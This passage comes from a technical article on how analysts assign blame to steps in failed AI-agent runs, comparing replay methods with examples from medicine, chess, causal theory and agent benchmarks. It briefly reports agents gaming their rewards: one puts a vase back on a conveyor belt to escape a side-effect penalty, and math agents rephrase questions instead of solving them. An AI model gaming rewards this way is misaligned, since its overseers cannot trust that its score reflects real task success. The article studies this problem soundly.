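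The choice of k therefore matters, and nothing in the run determines it. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping k fairly low when the environment is very unpredictable. In their simulations, the number of different plans grew quickly with k in such environments, and a person reviewing the run would have to look through them all. A limit on the number of changes also treats all changes as equally easy, although one new habit may be much harder for an agent to learn than another.

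*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) applied the idea to the records of 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The outcome was the patient's total score for organ failure over 10 to 20 of these four-hour periods. Because measurements like blood pressure vary continuously, the analyst can no longer list every state, and the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. The paper's search method still found the best plan without trying every sequence. For a run of 12 periods with three changes, the computation was equivalent to checking about 7,000 of more than 3 million sequences.

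With three changes allowed, the median patient's score would have improved by only 5%. For 176 patients, about 1% of the total, the improvement would have been at least 15%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that most of the doctors' choices were close to optimal. The three-change result doesn't establish this by itself, since full optimal play might gain more, but the average gain also grew more slowly as they allowed more changes. All these figures come from a model of patient responses that they fitted to the same records. Nobody can return a patient to an earlier state to check the model's predictions, as an analyst can with a software agent.

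### Chess engines and human players

Chess players use optimal continuation whenever they check a game with an engine, a program that searches many moves ahead. The engine evaluates positions in units worth roughly one pawn, and the loss from a move is how far its evaluation falls below that of the best move. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses this loss to measure how well people play. In one of its examples, Black's queen captures on b2, which the engine evaluates as a slight mistake that leaves White 1.14 units ahead.

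The evaluation estimates the result if both sides play perfectly from then on. For positions with few pieces, the result is known exactly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes how programmers build tablebases, which are complete lists of such positions, by starting from finished games and working backwards. This is Murphy's procedure with an opponent who also makes the best choice at every turn.

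Ordinary players do not continue perfectly, so the best move for an engine may not be the best move for them. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine restricted to the strength of an average club player with people of about the same rating. From positions with the same expected score, the people scored about 0.08 points less per game on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. The gap was larger late in the game and in positions with a bigger advantage, where precise calculation matters most. It would presumably also be larger between people and a perfect player.

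*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for people, because the advantage they show exists only for someone who can find a long series of exact moves. A player who turns down a complicated win for a simpler position loses points on the engine's scale, even if players of that strength win more often from the simpler position. A bolder player who chooses the complicated position and then fails to find the winning moves loses points only on those later moves.

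Researchers can measure how hard a position is for people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) trained models on 182 million human blunders and 272 million other moves to predict whether a player would blunder in a given position. An analyst could use such predictions to lower the value of difficult positions, but this would replace optimal continuation with a forecast of how people play.

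### When nobody knows the best actions

Outside tablebases and small examples, the best continuation is usually unknown, so the analyst needs a substitute. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses engines, while acknowledging that chess is unsolved. It argues that engines have long played better than any human, so a large loss by their evaluation still indicates a real failure to find good moves. For a language-model agent, the substitute may be a stronger model or a known solution to the task.

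A strong model can be imperfect and still lead to the right verdict. Suppose the substitute for the coding agent always repairs its rewrites but runs the tests only with probability p. A rewrite then succeeds with probability p + 0.2(1 − p), which is higher than the patch's 0.60 whenever p is above one half. Replay with a substitute that tests more than half the time therefore correctly favors the rewrite, although it understates the rewrite's lead. If the substitute tests less often than that, the rewrite looks worse than the patch because the substitute skips too many tests.

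In the ALFWorld run described earlier, the strongest of the three models succeeded from every starting point, with or without a replacement. By this standard, none of the three steps examined made success impossible, so the cause of the failure must be elsewhere in the run. That is useful to know, but a developer has no step to correct until someone examines more of the run.

A known solution is more limited. It proves that success was possible from the start, but an agent that has already deleted a file or edited the wrong function needs a different solution. To judge the later steps, the analyst has to know the best actions in situations that a perfect agent would never get into. Moodie and colleagues point out that an optimal treatment rule also covers histories in which earlier treatment was poor. In the coding example, a perfect agent would never need the untested repair, but the analyst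 needs its value of 0.20 to calculate how much worse it was to submit the code.

If the optimum is estimated from data, errors in the estimate can reverse which decision gets blamed. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, repeated the HIV simulation with 1,000 patients and several methods. One method, which fitted an overly simple regression to the expected outcome at each stage, put the treatment thresholds at about 199 and 319 on average, instead of 250 and 360. Giving AZT at six months to a patient with a count of 340 raises the expected final count by 40, but according to the fitted model the treatment lowers it by about 32, so the doctor would be blamed for the right decision. Another method, which focused on the effect of the treatment and on how doctors had prescribed it, came within one cell of both thresholds.

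### Reckless early choices

An agent that never repairs its code should not rewrite a whole function, yet under optimal continuation the rewrite has zero regret because a more capable agent could have made it work. Many people would call the choice reckless, just as they would criticise a weak swimmer for setting out across a lake that a strong swimmer could cross easily.

One answer is that the blame has only moved to the agent's failure to test and repair, where a correction would do more good. This is convincing if the developer can teach the agent to do both. If not, a correction chosen by regret relies on a plan that the agent cannot carry out.

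The analyst can account for permanent limits by leaving out actions the agent cannot take. If the coding agent has no tool for running tests, the best continuation after a rewrite is an untested repair, worth 0.20. The rewrite then has a regret of 0.40, because the patch was the better choice for this agent. The analyst still has to decide which failings are limits and which are mistakes. If every habit counts as a limit, the best continuation is whatever the agent would have done anyway, and optimal continuation becomes the same as own-policy continuation.

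### The benefit of hindsight

The best actions may also depend on facts that the agent could not have known. Suppose the analyst continues the coding run with a model that has seen the solution and knows where the bug is. This model can always repair the rewrite without running any tests. Skipping the tests then has a regret of 0 instead of 0.80, and submitting has a regret of 1 instead of 0.20. When the continuation model already has the information, gathering it adds no value, so the agent isn't penalized for failing to gather it before acting.

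Murphy's definition avoids this because it lets the best treatment at each stage depend only on the patient's history up to that point. The analyst can impose the same rule on a replay by giving the substitute model only what the agent had seen. The rule is hard to enforce if the model saw the solution during training, or if the person who proposes the replacement has read the log to the end.

Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose again that the coding agent cannot run tests. The patch is then the right choice, because its success probability is 0.60, compared with 0.20 for a rewrite and repair. The agent chooses the patch, and it fails. Murphy's regret is 0, because it averages over good and bad luck. A search that keeps the luck of the recorded run gives the patch a value of 0, since it is now known to fail. If this failure doesn't change the probability that the repair would have worked,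 the rewrite still has a value of 0.20 and looks like the better choice.

Searches for a limited number of changes take the luck of the recorded case into account. Tsirtsis and colleagues infer from each recorded transition what the chance events may have been, and adjust the probabilities P accordingly. That luck is relevant because they aim to explain what would have helped in this particular case. However, they warn that actions chosen by an optimal policy can look suboptimal in retrospect. In their simulations, the recorded decisions followed the optimal policy 95% of the time, and the search still found improvements on average.

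The sepsis study goes further. Its model infers the chance events exactly and then treats each patient's response as fully predictable, so part of the 5% improvement may be something no doctor could have planned. This strengthens the conclusion that the typical doctor did well and weakens any accusation against the doctors of the 176 patients with the largest improvements. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose that experts examine these cases more closely, and do not treat the computed improvement as proof of a mistake.

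## The case for a fixed reference policy

Own-policy continuation makes a step's score depend on one agent's habits, and optimal continuation requires analysts to know the best actions, which they seldom do. A fixed reference policy avoids both problems. The analyst picks a rule for the later steps, such as stopping at once or following a checklist, and uses it in every replay of every agent.

Suppose two coding agents both rewrite a function that they could have patched. One is the agent from the earlier example, and the other is its retrained version, which always repairs a rewrite after testing it. If each agent continues with its own policy, choosing the rewrite lowers the first agent's result by 0.55 and the second's by only 0.10. The agents made the same decision in the same situation, so these scores differ only because of what each would have done later. If coin flips decide the later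 steps, the rewrite lowers both agents' results by 0.30. If both simply submit, it lowers them by 0.60. Anyone who wants to rank many agents, or compare this year's version with last year's, has a reason to prefer scores that use the same continuation policy for every agent.

A fixed reference can also isolate the effect of a single step. Under own-policy continuation, a better action may help mainly because it prompts the agent to act differently afterwards. If the agent instead does nothing after either action, any difference in the outcome comes from the action's own effect on the world.

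### One treatment, then none

Statisticians have long used this comparison for treatments given in sequence. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) reviews a family of models that James Robins began developing in the 1980s. Its motivating example is a drug for anaemia in dialysis patients. Doctors give more of the drug to patients with low red-cell counts, but earlier doses have changed those counts, so an ordinary regression cannot separate the effects of early and late doses.

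Robins's models describe each dose by a "blip" function, the effect of giving one treatment and then no more:

γ_t(h, a) = E[ Y(a, then nothing) − Y(nothing, then nothing) | h ]

Here h is the patient's history up to time t, a is the treatment received at t, and Y is the final outcome. In the notation for replays, this is Q_0(s, a) − Q_0(s, 0), where 0 stands for doing nothing. It is the two-sided score with its sign reversed and with doing nothing as both the replacement action and the continuation policy. Murphy's regret function has the same structure, with the best treatment in place of no treatment.

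On average, a patient's blips add up to the whole difference in outcome between the treatments the patient received and no treatment. The analyst starts with the final outcome and subtracts the blip of the last treatment, which leaves the outcome expected without that treatment. Subtracting the blip before it removes one more treatment, and so on back to the start. Most replay scores, including those in the earlier table for the coding agent, don't add up this way.

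The drawback is that when several steps work together, the last one gets all the credit. Suppose the coding agent rewrites the function, runs the tests, repairs the bug and succeeds, and suppose "nothing" means skipping the tests and submitting. The repair then has a blip of 1, because submitting the tested but unrepaired code would have failed. Running the tests has a blip of 0, because an agent that submits right after testing still fails. Yet without the tests, the repair would have worked only 20% of the time.

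The same thing happens in Vansteelandt and Joffe's example of a two-treatment model. The model includes a term for how the first treatment changes the effect of the second. This term belongs entirely to the second blip, so a preparatory step gets credit only for what it would achieve without any follow-up.

### Excursions from a treatment schedule

Some trials randomise treatment hundreds of times for each person, which lets researchers compare different continuations on real data. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Russell and colleagues, 2020) describes HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.6, unless the person was unavailable, for example because they were driving or already walking. The main outcome was the number of steps the person took in the next 30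 minutes.

The causal excursion effect is the average difference in outcome between sending and not sending a suggestion at one of these 210 decision points. The earlier suggestions follow the trial's random schedule, and the "excursion" is the departure from that schedule.

Researchers need to choose a continuation policy only when the outcome is measured after the next decision point. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials*, define the effect for any rule that governs later treatments, and point out that the choice of rule changes how the effect is interpreted. Researchers have used two rules in particular. If the rule is to give no further treatment, the effect is what a single treatment achieves with none after it. If the trial's schedule resumes, the effect is what one extra treatment adds to the service as it normally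 runs.

The two can differ considerably when suggestions interfere with each other. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, studies outcomes measured at the end of a trial and gives an example in which people tire of suggestions that come in succession. To put invented numbers on it, let each suggestion add 10 points to a final health score, and let each pair of consecutive suggestions take away 5. For a suggestion in the middle of the trial, the effects are:

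| Chance of a suggestion at each decision point | No suggestions afterwards | Schedule resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 − 3 = **7** | 10 − 3 − 3 = **4** |
| 0.2 | 10 − 1 = **9** | 10 − 1 − 1 = **8** |

Both columns include the interference with the previous suggestion, because earlier suggestions follow the schedule in either case, but only the right-hand column includes the interference with the next one. A developer who intends to keep sending suggestions at the higher rate should therefore expect 4 points from an extra suggestion, not 7.

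Doing nothing afterwards can also hide harm. In another of Qian's examples, a treatment makes people less likely to be available for the next one. If the schedule resumes, the effect of the first treatment falls by the benefit people lose from missing later treatment. If no treatment would have followed, they lose nothing. Similarly, if an agent uses up its budget or locks itself out of an account, a replay in which it then does nothing would not show the resulting loss.

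Letting the schedule resume also makes the effect easier to estimate from trial data. To estimate the effect with no treatment afterwards, researchers can use only the stretches in which the app sent nothing. In *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, Lin and Qian (2026) weight each such stretch by the inverse of its probability. At the HeartSteps rate, a run of four decision points without a suggestion has probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, if the person is always available. Each of these stretches therefore counts about 39 times, which makes the estimate noisy.

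Qian adds that blip models for hundreds of decision points need more parameters than such a trial can estimate without strong assumptions. Qian let the schedule resume and found that early HeartSteps suggestions had a larger effect on habits at the end of the study than later ones did. Someone replaying a software agent does not face this shortage of data, because they can make the agent stop.

The trial's schedule is the app's own policy, so letting the schedule resume is a form of own-policy continuation. The schedule becomes a fixed reference when an analyst uses it to judge suggestions that a different app chose.

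### Inaction as a baseline for side effects

When AI safety researchers want an agent to reach its goal without needless disruption, they use inaction as a reference. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduce the agent's reward by a penalty that depends on how far the world has moved from a baseline state. The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, which can be defined in several ways.

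One baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small simulated world where a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a disruption for the rest of the run. With several versions of the penalty for disruption, the agent learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

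The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It starts from the state just before the agent's latest action and replaces only that action with doing nothing. The agent is then penalised at most once for moving the vase, when it does so, and gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty that used this baseline prevented the behaviour.

Comparing the two states immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on the belt, so the penalty never includes the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing, from both the state after the action and the baseline state, and compare the results. The vase breaks only in the rollout that starts after the action. This is the blip comparison with disruption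 as the outcome.

They also give an example in which doing nothing is a bad default. An agent is driving a car on a winding road and spills coffee inside it. If the agent does nothing from then on, the car crashes with or without the spill, so the agent receives no penalty for the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one without reference to the task.

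Long tasks for language-model agents raise the same difficulty. A coding agent that stops halfway usually leaves the bug in place, so it scores 0 whether or not it found the right file and reproduced the error. Partial credit for unfinished work would help, but only if the checker can recognise useful preparation.

### Random actions and standard routines

A random policy at least has some chance of using later opportunities. In the coding example, running the tests scores 0 if the agent then does nothing, and 0.40 if coin flips decide whether it repairs the code. In a long task, though, random actions almost never succeed, so the scores shrink towards 0 again.

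A standard routine can do better. Suppose a team's checklist requires its agents to run the tests after a rewrite and then attempt a repair. If the agent follows this checklist after the changed step, every step gets the same score as it would under optimal play. The analyst only needs to know that the checklist is the team's normal practice, not that it is optimal.

Li and colleagues compared a random policy with a routine in DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They used Shapley values to divide credit for the success of one optimal 13-step run among its actions. Each calculation needed a baseline policy to supply alternatives to the recorded actions.

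When the baseline chose at random among the seven available actions, all 13 steps received nearly equal credit. Every step had to be right for the run to succeed, and a random policy was unlikely to get any given step right. Credit declined somewhat after the door was open, because from there a random agent sometimes reaches the goal.

The other baseline only followed the shortest path to the goal, ignoring walls, so it never picked up the key or unlocked the door. The steps after the door received almost no credit, because the baseline would have made the same moves. The credit went in equal parts to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline could not replicate. Li and colleagues conclude that credit is always relative to the baseline. The second result is more useful to a developer whose robot can already navigate, because it shows what the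 robot still has to learn.

The baseline in this experiment is only part of the continuation policy, because it supplies actions only at the steps the analyst changes. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action on the recorded path and follows its own policy off it. The continuation is therefore the agent's own policy under any baseline if the analyst changes only one step, while the baseline controls the whole run if the analyst changes every step. Shapley values average over these cases and all those in between, so the DoorKey results mix the effect of the replacements with the effect of the continuation.

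In the coding example, the two can vary separately. The table below shows two-sided scores for two kinds of replacement: the correction used before (patch, test or repair), and a coin flip between that correction and the recorded action.

| Replacement | Continuation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Own policy | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Coin flip | Own policy | **0.275** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
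| Correction | Coin flips | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| Coin flip | Coin flips | 0.15 | **0.20** | 0.10 |

Choosing the replacement action by coin flip halves every score, because half the time the replacement is the action the agent took anyway. The steps still rank in the same order by score. Changing the continuation policy alters that ranking, moving the highest score from the rewrite to the skipped tests.

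A baseline that favours some of the recorded actions can also change the order. A baseline that always rewrites would give step 1 a score of 0 under every continuation, just as the navigation-only baseline gave almost no credit to the steps after the door. If a report mentions only "the baseline", readers cannot tell which of these effects produced the scores.

### Another model finishes the run

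A second model can also serve as the reference. It can respond to whatever situation the agent leaves behind, which a fixed routine may not be able to do. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, used this arrangement to improve language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. They call the second model the "prover" and score each step by how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer:

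A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

Here μ is the prover, Q_μ(s, a) is its chance of success after the step, and V_μ(s) is its chance before the step. They estimated these chances by having the prover complete many partial solutions. They then trained a model, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict the score, so that the prover does not have to finish every new solution.

Using the agent itself as the prover has two drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own step scores would lead to exactly the same updates as training on final answers alone. And on problems the agent almost never solves, its chance of success stays near 0 whatever step it takes.

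A very weak prover also has the second problem. A very strong one has the opposite, because it can reach the answer from almost anywhere. If the agent restates the question, a strong prover succeeds as often after the restatement as before it, so the step scores 0, but most useful steps also score 0 for the same reason. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded agents with a strong prover's chance of success after a step, without subtracting its chance before the step, the agents learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

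Letting the prover make K attempts and keeping the best one makes it stronger. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the prover can recognise a correct answer, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose one step leaves the agent with a 10% chance of success and another with 30%. The difference in success probability is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.32 with two and 0.42 with four. With 32 attempts it falls to 0.03, because the prover then nearly always succeeds after either step.

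Setlur and colleagues' experiments with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters followed this pattern. When the smallest model searched for solutions, a prover with four attempts gave better results than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it served as its own prover. Overall, search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and picking the one that a verifier of final answers rated highest.

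Setlur and colleagues' theoretical analysis gives two conditions for a good prover. Its scores must differ enough between the steps the agent might take, and they must not conflict too strongly with the agent's own chances of success. They also added the prover's score to the agent's own value instead of using it alone. The experiments measured how much the agents improved, but did not test whether a low score identifies the step that made a solution fail.

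The same problem arose when the strongest model in Liao and Liang's household task finished the failed run, and every replacement scored 0. That is only one run, but it suggests an analyst should check how often the reference model succeeds from the recorded states before using that model to assign blame. If it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, the analyst will learn little about the steps from its scores.

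### The choice of yardstick

Critics can object that the analyst's choice of reference policy determines what gets blamed. In the coding example, an analyst can give the patch any score from −0.40 to 0.60 relative to the rewrite by choosing how reliably the reference policy tests and repairs. An analyst who already suspects the rewrite can choose a reference policy that confirms the suspicion.

A reference policy can favour some agents over others even when it is the same for all of them. A policy of doing nothing favours an agent that leaves its work in a usable state after each step. An agent that takes the program apart first and reassembles it later will look bad for most of the run, even if it completes more tasks.

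Part of the reply is that an analyst who names the reference before looking at any run cannot tailor it to a suspect, and anyone who disagrees with the choice can repeat the replays with a different one. This procedure prevents manipulation but does not show that the reference was sensible.

A fixed reference policy is easier to defend when it corresponds to a real alternative. Lin and Qian acknowledge that their excursion effect depends on the trial's schedule, which determined the messages people had already received. They consider this dependence useful because it lets them use the effect to judge whether the app should send more or fewer messages than it does now. The same reasoning applies to the steps after a change. If an operator would really switch the agent off after a suspicious action, doing nothing is the right continuation. If a standard script or another model would take over,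 the analyst should let it finish the replay. If none of these would happen, the scores describe a situation that will never arise and are useful only for comparing agents.

Setlur and colleagues' two conditions offer another way to choose a reference, by testing which one separates the steps well. But they also require the prover to broadly agree with the agent, so the choice again depends on the agent's own policy, and the resulting reference may not suit other agents.

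An analyst can also use several reference policies and check which verdicts hold under all of them. In the failed coding run, repairing does better than submitting under all the continuations considered so far, and skipping the tests never does better than running them. Whether the patch does better than the rewrite depends on the continuation. The analyst can safely tell the developer to have the agent attempt a repair before it submits a rewrite, but cannot say whether the agent should have rewritten the function without specifying the policy that would take over afterward.

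## The case for repeating the recorded actions

Recorded-action replay takes the later actions from the log of the failed run, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a reference policy. The original run and the replay then differ in only one action. If the chance events are also the same, any difference in outcome must come from that action.

This kind of replay needs no access to the agent, so it works even when a company has withdrawn the model or when people made some of the later decisions. It also avoids the cost of calling a language model. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs four times each without any such calls. Because the replay stays close to the original run, someone who knows the log can follow it easily.

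Copying the recorded actions changes only one action, though defenders of own-policy continuation would object that it also overrides the agent's policy at every later step. Counting changed actions is better than counting changed mechanisms for someone who wants to know what an action did to the world, leaving aside how the agent would have reacted to the result.

### Holding later actions at their actual values

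Theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, support copying. The simplest is the but-for test used in law, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails when another action would have produced the same outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always takes one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity, and the victim dies. Otherwise, the assassin would have poisoned it at the second, so the first poisoning is not a cause under the but-for test. Own-policy replay also gives the first poisoning a score of 0. It would give the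 same score to an agent's deletion of a customer's file at step 4 if the agent would otherwise have deleted the file at step 5.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. In the version that Triantafyllou and colleagues apply to agents, a set of actions A is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The agents took the actions in A, and the outcome occurred.
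2. The outcome would not have occurred if the agents had acted differently in A while some set W of other actions kept their recorded values.
3. No smaller part of A meets the first two conditions.

In the poisoning case, W contains the assassin's second action, which in the actual run was to leave the water alone. If we hold that action fixed and remove the first poisoning, the victim survives, so the first poisoning is a cause.

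Recorded-action replay is the same test with every later action in W. If the replay reverses the outcome under the same chance events, the changed action is an actual cause by this definition. An action can also be an actual cause when the replay does not reverse the outcome, because the definition allows W to be smaller or empty. The coding agent's failure to run the tests is an example. Running them can help only if the agent then repairs the code, but the replay repeats the recorded action, which is to submit.

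### Later actions that were responses

Triantafyllou and colleagues give a second example in which holding the later action fixed gives a strange result. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine, the victim would have lived. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have killed the victim either way.

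| Change to the run | Own-policy continuation | Recorded-action replay | Verdict of Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin passes up the first opportunity | Victim dies | Victim lives | The first poisoning was a cause |
| Bodyguard puts the antidote in the wine | Victim dies | Victim lives | The bodyguard's choice was not a cause |

Neither continuation gives the intuitive answer in both cases. Some philosophers and computer scientists try to fix the definition by ruling out abnormal scenarios, such as one in which the assassin knowingly poisons the drink that contains the antidote. But in this example, the victim survives only if the poison and antidote end up in the same drink, so if that scenario is ruled out, nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoning.

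Triantafyllou and colleagues instead propose two properties a definition should have. The properties rely on an agent's information state, which is everything its policy uses to choose an action.

- Counterfactual eligibility: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the changed scenario.
- Actual cause-witness minimality: no smaller combination of changed and held actions is enough to establish a cause.

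The bodyguard's choice violates the second property. To show that it is a cause, we have to change the bodyguard's action while holding the assassin's fixed, but changing the assassin's action alone is enough. The standard definition misses this because its third condition applies only to A, not W.

Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have had to change, or stay the same, to avert the outcome. The actions in this set that agents took in an unchanged information state form the cause, and the rest are background conditions, called the contingency. By this definition, the first poisoning is to blame and the bodyguard is not. Unlike recorded-action replay, the definition also allows a later action to take a value that is not in the log, if that action is part of the contingency.

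### Responsibility in a card game

Whether an action belongs to the cause or the contingency affects how much responsibility an agent bears. A measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, and takes the largest such fraction. Under this measure, an assassin who would not have tried again has responsibility 1, while one who would have tried again has only 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this perverse. Their measures leave an agent's own contingency actions out of the total, so both assassins get 1.

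Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In their version, two teams of two players each hold cards numbered from 1 to N. Every round reveals a prize, each player plays a card, and the team with the higher total takes the prize. Two agents with simple fixed rules played against opponents who chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure.

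When each agent has six cards, the agents take 12 actions in a game. Judged by the eligibility standard, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included two or more of these actions in a cause in at least half of the games. The but-for test wrongly included three or more, also in at least half of the games. Most games also had at least four Halpern–Pearl causes that violated minimality, usually out of 13 or more.

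Correcting the violations shifted the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50 to 112 per cent in any one game, depending on the measure. These maximums do not indicate the typical shift. The effect also varies by type of violation. Under the Chockler–Halpern measure, correcting for minimality changed the result in only one of the 250 games.

### Recorded actions that no longer fit

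Holding a recorded action fixed can mean assuming that an agent makes a move its own rule would not have chosen. In one five-card game, the prizes came up in descending order, every player matched them, and the game ended in a draw. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the second agent would have won the game for its team by opening with its 1 instead of its 5, assuming it then played its 4, as recorded. Its own rule would have made it play the 5 on that turn.

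The agent could not have repeated all of its recorded plays, because the last of them was the 1 it had just played. Any change in this game creates the same problem, since each player uses every card exactly once. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids the problem by leaving the impossible action out of W. An analyst who copies the whole log needs a rule for impossible actions, such as skipping them or stopping the run, and that rule becomes part of the continuation policy.

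Other copied actions can still be carried out but serve no purpose. Suppose a second coding agent, like the first, rewrites the function and skips the tests, but then attempts a repair that fails. The table gives the two-sided scores for both agents' runs under recorded-action replay.

| Recorded run | Step 1: patch instead of rewrite | Step 2: test instead of skip |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, skip, submit | 0.60 − 0 = **0.60** | 0 − 0 = **0** |
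| Rewrite, skip, repair | 0.60 − 0.20 = **0.40** | 1 − 0.20 = **0.80** |

When the analyst replaces the second agent's rewrite with a patch, the copied log still includes the later repair of that rewrite. This does no harm in the example, but a real edit command might fail or damage the patch. In the second column, the first agent receives no blame for skipping the tests and the second receives 0.80, even though both skipped them in the same situation. The scores differ because of what each agent did next. Skipping the tests looks harmless in the first run only because the agent went on to make another mistake.

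An analyst who copies later actions should at least run them again rather than reuse the logged results, because a database reply from the original run may describe records that the changed action has removed. Luan and colleagues' replay system avoids this by calling live tools from the changed step onwards.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon live agents depart from their logs by restoring coding agents partway through software tasks and letting either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over 30% of the way through, the first difference from the log came so early that only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. This overstates the effect of changing a single action, because a different model makes every later decision.

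The control runs, in which the same model continued and nothing was changed, are more informative. Between 50% and 96% of them departed from the log, depending on the model and the restart point, even though Gonuguntla had turned off random sampling. The smaller model's runs departed much more often, which Gonuguntla attributes to how that model's server batches requests. A log therefore records only one of the routes an agent might take from the same position. None of the 359 control runs changed the outcome, but this is weak evidence that departures are harmless, because the agents solved at most 3% of the tasks.

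### Fixed-log replay against intervention

Averaging over many logs does not solve the problem. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies programs that collect their own training data, such as one that learns which of two slot machines to play, and examines how the final program would differ if one early observation had counted for more or less. In a fixed-log replay, the changed learner receives the recorded later data, whereas in an intervention it collects new data. The setting differs from a failed agent's run, but in both cases the replay holds fixed something that the change would have affected.

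For small changes, Rege proves that

effect of intervention = average replay effect + Σ (change in the probability of a future) × (final result in that future)

where the sum runs over all possible futures. Replay leaves out the second term. Knowing the probability of every future under the original learner, and the result of replaying each one, is still not enough to recover it.

A two-round example from Rege's proofs shows how replay can miss an effect that normal logs can't reveal. Let θ be the extra weight on the first observation, so θ is 0 in every normal run. The final result is the second-round reward, which is 1 with probability σ(γθ) and 0 otherwise. Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and γ describes how strongly the environment reacts to the learner. In every normal run the probability is σ(0) = 1/2 whatever γ is, so no collection of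 normal logs contains any information about γ. Replaying a recorded reward returns the same reward, so replay always shows an effect of zero. The true effect of a small increase in θ is γ/4 per unit, which can be large and either positive or negative.

Replay can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In Rege's slot-machine example, the learner plays machine 1 with some probability and machine 0 otherwise. After a reward, it raises the log-odds of the machine it played by the learning rate divided by the probability of having played it, so rewards from rarely played machines count for more. Suppose machine 1 always pays, machine 0 pays 95% of the time, and the learning rate in the second round is 2. In the first round, the learner plays machine 1 and wins, which raises its probability of playing machine 1 from 0.25 to 0.5. If that win had counted 10% more, the probability would have risen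 to 0.527. Rege's formulas give the following results.

| Second round | Probability, normal weight | Probability, 10% more weight | Final probability of machine 1, normal weight | Final probability of machine 1, 10% more weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Machine 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.449 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Machine 0 does not pay | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.500 | 0.527 |

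When replay keeps the second-round probabilities from the normal run, the average final probability of playing machine 1 falls slightly, from 0.512 to 0.511, because a learner that already favours machine 1 learns less from a win there and more from a win on machine 0. With live data collection, the average rises to 0.537 because the learner is also more likely to play machine 1 in the second round, and therefore to end up near 0.98 instead of near 0.02. An analyst who relied on replay would conclude that the first win made the learner slightly worse, when it actually helped.

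The reversal depends on large learning steps. Rege proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice. By analogy, copying an agent's later actions should do little harm when the changed step hardly affects the agent's later decisions. Copying them will mislead most when a better action helps mainly by prompting better decisions afterwards.

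An analyst with many logs can sometimes correct for the missing term. If the change affects the future only through the agent's choice of actions, and the analyst knows the probabilities of those choices, they can give more weight to the logs the changed agent would have been more likely to produce. Gonuguntla doubts this will work for language-model agents. Over 50 steps the weights multiply until a few logs dominate the estimate, and most actions that a different model would write never occur in the logs.

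### Recorded luck and fresh luck

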